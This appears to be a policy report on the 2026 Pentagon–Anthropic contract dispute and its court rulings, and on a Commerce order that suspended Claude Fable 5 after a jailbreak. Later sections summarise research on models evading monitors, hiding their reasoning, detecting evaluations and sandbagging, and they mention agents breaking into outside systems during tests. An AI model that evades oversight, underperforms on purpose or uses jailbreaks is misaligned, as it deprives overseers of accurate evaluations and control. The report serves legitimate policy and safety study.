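Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of what happened with Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him asking what would have happened if that model had fallen behind the frontier.

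### What each side wanted

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial chatbots. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person making the decision.

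Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained his reasons in emails to Michael that later became part of the court record. He argued that AI allows surveillance that lawmakers never had in mind. Agencies already buy location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could combine these records into profiles of millions of people. He also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. As for weapons, he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill the wrong people.

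Amodei told Michael that these limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. If so, Anthropic should have no reason to keep the limit on weapons once a model was reliable enough. But Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would betray the company's founding purpose. The Pentagon therefore had some reason to doubt that better test results would end the dispute.

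The Pentagon's main argument was that Congress, the courts and an elected president set the rules for the armed forces, and that a supplier that adds its own prohibitions takes some of that power without answering to voters. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Amodei agreed with part of the Pentagon's argument, writing in a public statement on February 26 that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

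The Pentagon also had a practical objection. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its two limits. Still, a commander under attack could reasonably object to having to call the supplier for an exception.

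The Pentagon had said it did not plan to cross either line, so the dispute was mainly about who could change the rule later. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main restriction is a Pentagon directive that requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and a defense secretary can rewrite it. Anthropic wanted a promise that would survive such a change, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to make the change without asking a vendor.

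### From the demand to the ban

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later appeals ruling at length, the media reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Michael wrote that an executive's questions to a contractor had made the Pentagon doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to its technology being used there.

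Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so asking a contractor was one of the few ways it could learn whether anyone was breaking its terms. The Pentagon then cited the questions as a reason to call the company a risk, which might well discourage other labs from asking.

At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would have a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later remarked that the threat to use the Act made sense only if Anthropic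 was essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with calling it a danger.

Amodei refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. Hegseth soon added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing, also sell to the Pentagon, so strict enforcement could have threatened Anthropic's ability to operate.

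Civilian agencies reacted at once. The General Services Administration suspended every Anthropic model on its platform for federal agencies, the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

Michael and Amodei kept trading contract drafts. On the morning of March 4, Michael wrote that he thought they were "very close here", and Anthropic received its formal designation the same day.

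### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon could have let its contracts with Anthropic run out and bought from someone else, and Anthropic had offered several times to help with the move. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon instead used a rarely invoked law on supply chain security. The Pentagon also relied on a second law, and *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary, explains that Anthropic received a separate letter under each law and had to challenge them in different courts.

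| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | US District Court for the Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law behind the label | Section 3252, a defense procurement law from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the court required | Sabotage or similar subversion | Manipulation that denies a function, whatever the motive |
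| First ruling | March 26: blocked the label for the time being | April 8: refused to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | August 27: label unlawful | September 25: label upheld, 2–1 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Blocked | In force; request for a rehearing pending |

In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements, and had acted without giving it a chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252, which Congress wrote with hostile infiltrators in mind. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason for acting was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had said in the press.

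Gellis and Masnick (2026) reported on the blog Techdirt that Lin permanently blocked the government's measures and canceled the designation. She said the Pentagon was free to choose its vendors and did not order it to buy Claude.

The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the military's judgment when it refused to suspend the label in April, while the United States was at war with Iran. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a conflict, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

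In its September ruling, the D.C. Circuit held that Anthropic's intentions, even if good, did not matter under the 2018 law. Anthropic had said that it could not switch Claude off remotely. Judge Gregory Katsas answered for the majority that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. He wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considers authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

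The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. It excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic later had a chance to object and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage", and that the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever lab replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

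The two courts disagreed about why the government acted, and there is evidence for both views. Lin noted that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised its work, and that officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the argument became public. The D.C. Circuit could point out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years without penalty until it refused the clause. The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin had to explain Trump's and Hegseth's posts, including the order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, which is hard to defend as a purchasing decision. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower decision to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

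The D.C. Circuit's reasoning matters for any lab that builds safety limits into its models. Under the majority's reading, a lab's ability to train refusals into a model can be grounds for excluding the lab, even if it has never used that ability against the Pentagon.

The ruling has drawn criticism. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words indicated a narrower purpose. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply chain risk. CCIA had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as had 149 former judges and a group of OpenAI and Google employees. The case summary lists one brief supporting the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First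 Policy Institute.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the losing side could still go to the Supreme Court.

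For now, the Pentagon is allowed to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. It cannot enforce Hegseth's wider ban, so defense contractors can still use Claude in their work for other customers.

### How long it took to replace Claude

Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. An internal memorandum in early March restated the deadline as 180 days, a period that ended at the beginning of September.

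The work was slow partly because Claude was built into other companies' products, including Palantir's Maven Smart System. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified use. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, that Maven had switched months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Even by his account, the Pentagon missed its own deadline, though only by weeks. It is unclear whether the remaining work moved by the end of September.

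In March, Reuters reported that some military staff and contractors were reluctant to give up Claude, which they considered better than the alternatives. Michael said in September that the Maven users who had tried newer versions of ChatGPT liked them much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. He had a strong interest in presenting the switch from Claude as a success, but his claim is plausible, since OpenAI had released several new models in the meantime.

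Another official told DefenseScoop anonymously that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which did not let users build agents or connect the models to their email. So even with an excellent replacement model, the Pentagon could have left some of its staff worse off than private customers.

Meanwhile, the government kept pursuing Anthropic's newest technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and briefed officials at several agencies. Amodei held talks at the White House ten days later. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos around the same time. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the administration was working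 out how to adopt Mythos against cyber threats when government lawyers defended the label in court in May.

A ban is hard to maintain if the banned supplier makes the best tool for an urgent job. That gives a lab some leverage, but only while it stays ahead in something the government needs.

### What the other labs agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's ban, and published some of the terms. They allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. They also require the handling of Americans' private information to follow existing law. After heavy criticism, OpenAI said within days that it had added a clause against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

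OpenAI's terms cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's, but they mostly restate rules the Pentagon already had to follow. Anthropic's limits would have applied even where the law allowed the use. OpenAI's limit on weapons depends partly on Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can weaken it by changing that policy. Its surveillance clause is stronger, though the word "intentionally" could allow an agency to collect data on Americans while looking for something else.

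xAI accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work shortly before the ultimatum to Anthropic, according to press reports. In April 2026 The Information reported that Google had agreed to any lawful government purpose. Its contract reportedly stated that the models were not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. But it gave Google no right to veto lawful operations, and obliged the company to help adjust its safety filters if the government asked.

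OpenAI argued that its technical controls would do more than contract language. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety software around them, and have cleared employees involved. According to a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had described was "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor that had just taken his customer, but there are good reasons to doubt that such controls can enforce these two limits.

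A safety filter is usually a smaller model that checks each request or answer and blocks the ones it classifies as harmful. It can catch open requests for forbidden help. But if an analyst asks a model to find the names that appear on two lists, the filter cannot determine whether the people are Americans, how the agency got the lists, or whether a judge approved the search. Similarly, a request to rank the vehicles in a photograph looks the same whether an officer will check the result or a drone will act on it.

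Running a model only in the cloud keeps it out of weapons that must work without a connection, but the model could still choose targets for connected weapons. Lab employees with security clearances could notice more than a filter can, if the Pentagon shows them the relevant work and the lab listens when they object. They may hesitate to object after the way the Pentagon treated Anthropic's questions about the Maduro operation.

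The D.C. Circuit's ruling adds a legal risk for OpenAI. If its software blocked a task that the Pentagon considered authorized, officials could argue that the company had manipulated its product's function. OpenAI would have a better defense than Anthropic if its contract expressly allows the filters, but no court has decided such a case.

### Making policy by contract

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, criticized the whole approach in the legal publication Lawfare as regulation by contract. Two parties privately settle questions that affect everyone, such as how far the military may use AI to watch citizens, and nobody else can take part or enforce the result.

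Contracts are a poor way to hold a government to safety terms. The government can usually end a contract whenever it wants, and if it breaks one, the supplier can generally claim money but not force it to comply. A company whose model reaches the military through another contractor often has no contract with the government covering that use. Terms can also change with each renewal, and the public may never see them.

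Presidents have long used federal contracts to make policy, for example by setting minimum wages for contractors' workers. The government can enforce such terms by inspecting a supplier's records and withholding payment. A lab would find it harder to check and enforce its terms with the Pentagon, because the work is secret and the government is both its customer and its regulator.

The objection applies to the Pentagon as much as to Anthropic, because Hegseth also made policy by contract when he told officials to put a lawful-use clause into every AI purchase. His clause left surveillance to existing laws, and Amodei pointed out that Congress had written those laws before AI could process data on this scale. Congress could settle both questions with a statute that applied to every lab and agency. Anthropic would then have no reason to refuse a lawful-use clause on those grounds, and the Pentagon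 would not have to negotiate them with each vendor.

Until Congress legislates, a contract limit may be the only restriction on some uses. A lab that insists on one can also prompt public debate, as Anthropic did. Critics are right that contracts are a poor substitute for legislation, but that is a weak reason for a lab to give up limits it considers necessary.

### What the dispute cost each side

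Anthropic lost its Pentagon agreement and some related business. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, switched to another lab's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers asked whether it was safe to keep dealing with Anthropic. The company told the court that if the measures stood in full, they could cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

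Judge Lin's injunction prevented most of that. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 suggests the label did not scare off many customers. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's money because it had other customers. But only the courts protected it from the order that contractors cut all ties with it, and a smaller lab might have gone bankrupt or given in before a judge ruled. Michael's March email suggests that Anthropic came fairly close to an agreement even after the ban, though the two sides may have understood "close" differently.

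The Pentagon spent more than six months moving to other models, during a war in which its forces relied on Claude, and a federal judge found that it had violated the Constitution. But it now has several vendors instead of one, "lawful use" terms from the labs that replaced Anthropic, and an appeals ruling that strengthens its position against the next lab that resists. If the appeals ruling stands, these gains will probably outlast the inconvenience.

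Hegseth was able to threaten Anthropic because he could turn to rival labs, as OpenAI's quick agreement confirmed. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court, but both companies still took the work.

Anthropic never agreed to drop its terms, but they restrict only the use of Claude, and the Pentagon now does nearly all its classified work with other models. For those models, the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons come mainly from existing law, the Pentagon's own directives and whatever promises the other labs obtained. Outsiders cannot check whether the Pentagon keeps those promises.

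## Can a government impose safety terms on labs it relies on?

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove limits from its models, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department wanted the company to add some. The department issued an order that kept Anthropic's strongest public model off the market for almost three weeks. To return it to the market, Anthropic tightened the model's safeguards and promised officials more access to future models. Most of what the government has asked of the labs since then is voluntary.

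### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, a newer version of April's Mythos that is equally good at finding security flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added filters that block most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of vetted organizations that use it to defend computer systems under Project Glasswing.

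Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on June 12 barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

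Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Export law gives the Commerce Department no general power to stop an American company from selling a chatbot to Americans. The order had that effect only because Anthropic could not tell its American customers from its foreign ones. A lab that checked nationality could have kept its American customers and would have been under less pressure to settle. Such checks may become more common, since the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify which of their own staff with access to the models are foreign nationals.

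### The legal power behind it

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells a single company that it needs a license for a certain kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once. The bureau has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

Bloomberg published the Anthropic letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but restricted foreign nationals from all countries. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

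It is also unclear whether a person who uses a model over the Internet receives an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a person who uses Fable receives only its answers, not its weights or code. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

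Commerce could reply that a foreign lab can ask a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country don't cover that version. If the possibility of slow, difficult reconstruction doesn't make sharing that version a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a model's answers one.

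Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the order easier to defend and calls its legal authority plausible. He argues that the weights clearly count as technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would reach only the company's foreign staff. That could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. He also suggests that some of a model's answers could count as technology if they contain what someone needs to build a controlled cyber weapon. According to the Harvard essay, however, the letter covered the models themselves and no particular kind of answer. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use by foreigners, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such use.

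The legal case for the order therefore looks fairly strong for the weights and weak for ordinary users of Fable. No court ruled on the order before Commerce withdrew it. Forecast International doubted in *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) that it would survive a challenge, but Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

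Anthropic had a good reason to negotiate over the export order rather than sue. In the Pentagon dispute, it won its first ruling 22 days after the formal designation, which was quick for a lawsuit, but it negotiated its way out of the export order in 18 days. A government can gain a lot from a doubtful legal power if the company loses sales every day the case lasts.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

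Commerce did not give specific details of its concern in its letter to Anthropic. The fullest public account of the government's side came from David Sacks, a former White House AI czar. He said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown that the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the company's response to the warning. Some news reports, based on anonymous sources, also mentioned a fear that a group linked to China would use the bypass to gain access to Mythos's abilities.

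Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a very different account. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known. When Anthropic later repeated the exercise, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration.

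Anthropic distinguishes between a narrow jailbreak, which gets one specific behavior past the safeguards, and a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of behaviors. Testers from the American and British governments, private firms and Anthropic had spent thousands of hours testing Fable without finding a universal jailbreak. The company thinks no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, labs would have to stop releasing new models.

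If Anthropic's tests are right, suspending Fable took little away from attackers, who could have used Kimi instead. The best argument for the government is that officials could not know on June 12 whether a request that got past the filters for a simple flaw would also work for a serious one. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds this persuasive and describes suspending quickly and broadly, and leaving the technical argument for later, as the conservative choice. This reasoning justifies the first few days of the suspension better than the two weeks that followed.

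Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards that prompted its order. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in defending its product.

Politics may also have played a part. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Hegseth, who was still fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the order. But two weeks later the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, which is hard to explain as a grudge against Anthropic alone.

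### What Anthropic conceded

The main technical concession was a new safety filter, which stops Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When the filter blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic admits that the filter also flags more harmless coding requests than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, after Fable returned, some users complained that it also refused basic biology questions.

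Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and assign its own engineers to help test them.
- It will quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the fixes.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing for government tests.
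- It will work with other labs toward a shared, voluntary standard.

Some of this was already happening, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for almost two years. The dedicated teams and the computing were larger additions. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the deal more briefly, saying Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity.

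Anthropic did not accept a license requirement for its next model, and it never agreed that the bypass had been dangerous. The published commitments include no penalties. But Commerce could send another letter at any time, so Anthropic has more reason to keep these promises than companies have to keep most voluntary pledges.

The company also used the episode to propose a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. Had it existed in June, the two sides would at least have been arguing about the same four criteria. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the last two, because it seems to have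 needed only a simple request. Its overall rating would depend on how the criteria are weighted, and Anthropic has not proposed weights.

### Why Mythos 5 came back first

On June 26 Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American organizations, while Fable remained unavailable. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the organizations included major companies as well as agencies, though some accounts describe them all as government bodies. They operate or defend critical infrastructure, according to *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026). The administration has not explained how it chose them.

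The early return of Mythos may be a sign that the government needed the model. InfoQ (2026) reported that Mythos had found 23,019 security issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. The National Security Agency had reportedly been using an earlier version since April. The organizations that protect power grids and banks would have felt the loss quickly. Sacks wrote that the administration wanted the matter settled "as soon as possible".

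The partial return has other possible explanations. The order had never barred Americans, and an organization can show that its staff are American much more easily than a consumer service can show that its users are. Amazon's technique defeated Fable's filters, whereas Mythos went only to users Anthropic had already vetted. The partial return may also have been a step in the negotiations, since Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress". Several news outlets thought industry criticism and fear of foreign competition had softened the government's position.

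Dependence probably played some part, but a government that could not do without Mythos would have exempted its own agencies on the first day, not after two weeks. It could wait partly because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so most users could fall back on Opus 4.8. As in the bargaining example, a threat is easier to carry out when the side making it has an alternative.

### Review before release

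Before the Fable order, the administration had already been moving toward reviewing new models. In May 2026 CAISI's parent department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the labs were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid more drastic measures.

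The main system grew out of the executive order of June 2, which invites labs to give officials early access to their models but does not let officials require licenses. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to write a secret test of a model's hacking ability. A model's score determines whether it counts as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

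OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family went through a review before this system was ready. On June 26 OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full launch at the government's request. It first limited access to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities, as South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported. The wider release followed in July. OpenAI was free to refuse, at least formally, but Anthropic's models had become unavailable two weeks earlier, so it had reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

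On August 3 an official announced that the voluntary framework was finished, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had read it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The next day the national cyber director's office reviewed it in a closed meeting with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). Officials told the companies that they would not test open-weight models for now, and those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details.

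The review does not cover foreign labs or American developers who publish their weights. That leaves a large gap, because Anthropic's tests suggested that a Chinese model could do what had worried officials about Fable.

The White House's framework for testing AI models was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. At the end of that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met President Trump and then signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which promised internal controls and independent audits. Before the meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic had both confirmed that their AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as continued self-regulation.

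In October Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed using Pentagon contracts to get more information from AI companies. Their bill would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. These companies would have to report who can access a model's weights, any theft or sabotage, and cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted on its own, among other things (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have 72 hours to report an incident such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious flaw or worrying behavior in a model. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still correct.

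The two sponsors seem to want different things from the bill. Banks spoke of insider threats and adversaries stealing technology, while Gillibrand spoke of the Pentagon deploying powerful AI without guardrails. The bill would give officials information that labs now share voluntarily, often about the same models the public uses. It would not let officials block a release, and a lab could avoid it by not selling to the Pentagon. The bill might not cover Anthropic, which the Pentagon has shut out.

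| Measure | What it asks of labs | Does it bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce order, June 12 | A license before any foreign national uses Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Yes, until Commerce lifted it on June 30 |
| Anthropic's commitments, June 30 | Early access, warnings, staff and computing for tests | No published penalty, though Commerce could restore the controls |
| Executive order of June 2 and the August framework | Up to 30 days of early access to closed models | No |
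| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | A first release to vetted partners only | No; OpenAI agreed to a request |
| CAISI testing agreements | Access for government testers | No; each lab chose to sign |
| Joint Commitment, September | Internal controls and independent audits | No, "morally binding" only |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill, October | Security reports from large Pentagon AI contractors | It would if Congress passed it |
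| California's frontier AI law | A published safety plan and reports of serious incidents | Yes, with fines |

Only two of these have ever bound a lab by law, and one lasted 18 days. But Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the federal arrangement works as a soft compliance system. She argued that a developer cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

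### Judging a model without building one

Officials who want to set safety terms have to know whether a model is dangerous and whether a fix works. Britain provides the best evidence on whether a government must build models to learn this. Its AI Security Institute, which grew out of a task force the government set up in 2023 with £100 million, has never trained a frontier model. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 leading models, some before release, and had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it examined. The jailbreaks were getting harder to find, taking experts hours instead of minutes.

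Testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Fable in the weeks before launch, which was an achievement. But in the institute's earlier work someone always found one eventually, and Anthropic expects the same to happen with Fable.

In December 2026 the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that recent models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what that reasoning reveals when asked. The institute also told models to break out of simulated test environments with deliberately weak security. Newer models got past a monitor more often when it could see only their actions. The institute concluded that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

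The institute also tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety.

A government that trained its own frontier model would learn how that model behaves, but Claude and GPT would be just as hard to understand. Its staff would know better which questions to ask a lab, but they could learn much of that by doing a modest training run or modifying open-weight models.

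Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), mostly from the British institute, did such work in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained several models, some of them to do badly on certain tests on purpose. A second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably by questioning them or examining their internal workings. However, further training on a single correct example restored a model's full ability. A tester therefore needs permission to train a copy of the lab's model and the skill to do it. Researchers had taught the models in this study to hide their abilities, and a model that learned to do so by itself might be harder to catch.

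Neither the British institute nor CAISI has a legal right to demand a model, so both depend on labs to grant access. In 2024 Politico reported that most leading labs had still not given the British institute early access, months after agreeing to it in principle at an international summit. More labs have cooperated since.

Good testing also doesn't guarantee that ministers or cabinet secretaries will listen to the testers. American officials had helped test Fable before its launch, and Commerce suspended it three days afterward because of a report from a private company. Anthropic complained that at first it received only spoken evidence of the problem. It is unclear how much say the government's own experts had in the June decision.

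### Evaluators inside the labs

Some outsiders now have more access to the labs than government testers do. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from the nonprofit evaluator METR much the same access as its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering an agreed area of work. The four organizations can publish their own findings, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

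An evaluator inside a lab can look at unreleased models, read internal messages and ask engineers what went wrong in training. A government tester who receives a finished model a few weeks before launch sees none of that. Inside access matters more as models become harder to judge from their behavior alone.

But the labs decide which evaluators get access, what they can examine and for how long. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's October assessment may have only protected trade secrets, as the company said, but readers have to trust both organizations on that. An evaluator that wants to be invited back also has some reason to soften its criticism, even if its staff are scrupulous.

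Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners have their access by law, the bank cannot ask them to leave, and their agency can order the bank to change what it does. METR can publish a critical report, but acting on it is up to Anthropic, its customers or the government.

The two approaches would work better together. A law could give government testers or government-approved evaluators the access that METR now has by invitation. They would still need enough staff and a secure way to handle trade secrets. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that few organizations can do this work.

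### One-off orders and the missing statute

Critics of the June order objected mainly to its unpredictability. Businesses that had built Fable into their software lost it on a Friday evening, though they had done nothing wrong. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned American developers that the government could suspend their main products with little warning. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask how officials judged models and why they had restricted Anthropic's. The senators wanted public rules instead of changing instructions.

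The main reply is that officials had no better tool. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that Commerce may have no option but private, one-off orders unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules. A newly discovered jailbreak may also be too urgent for ordinary rulemaking, which takes months.

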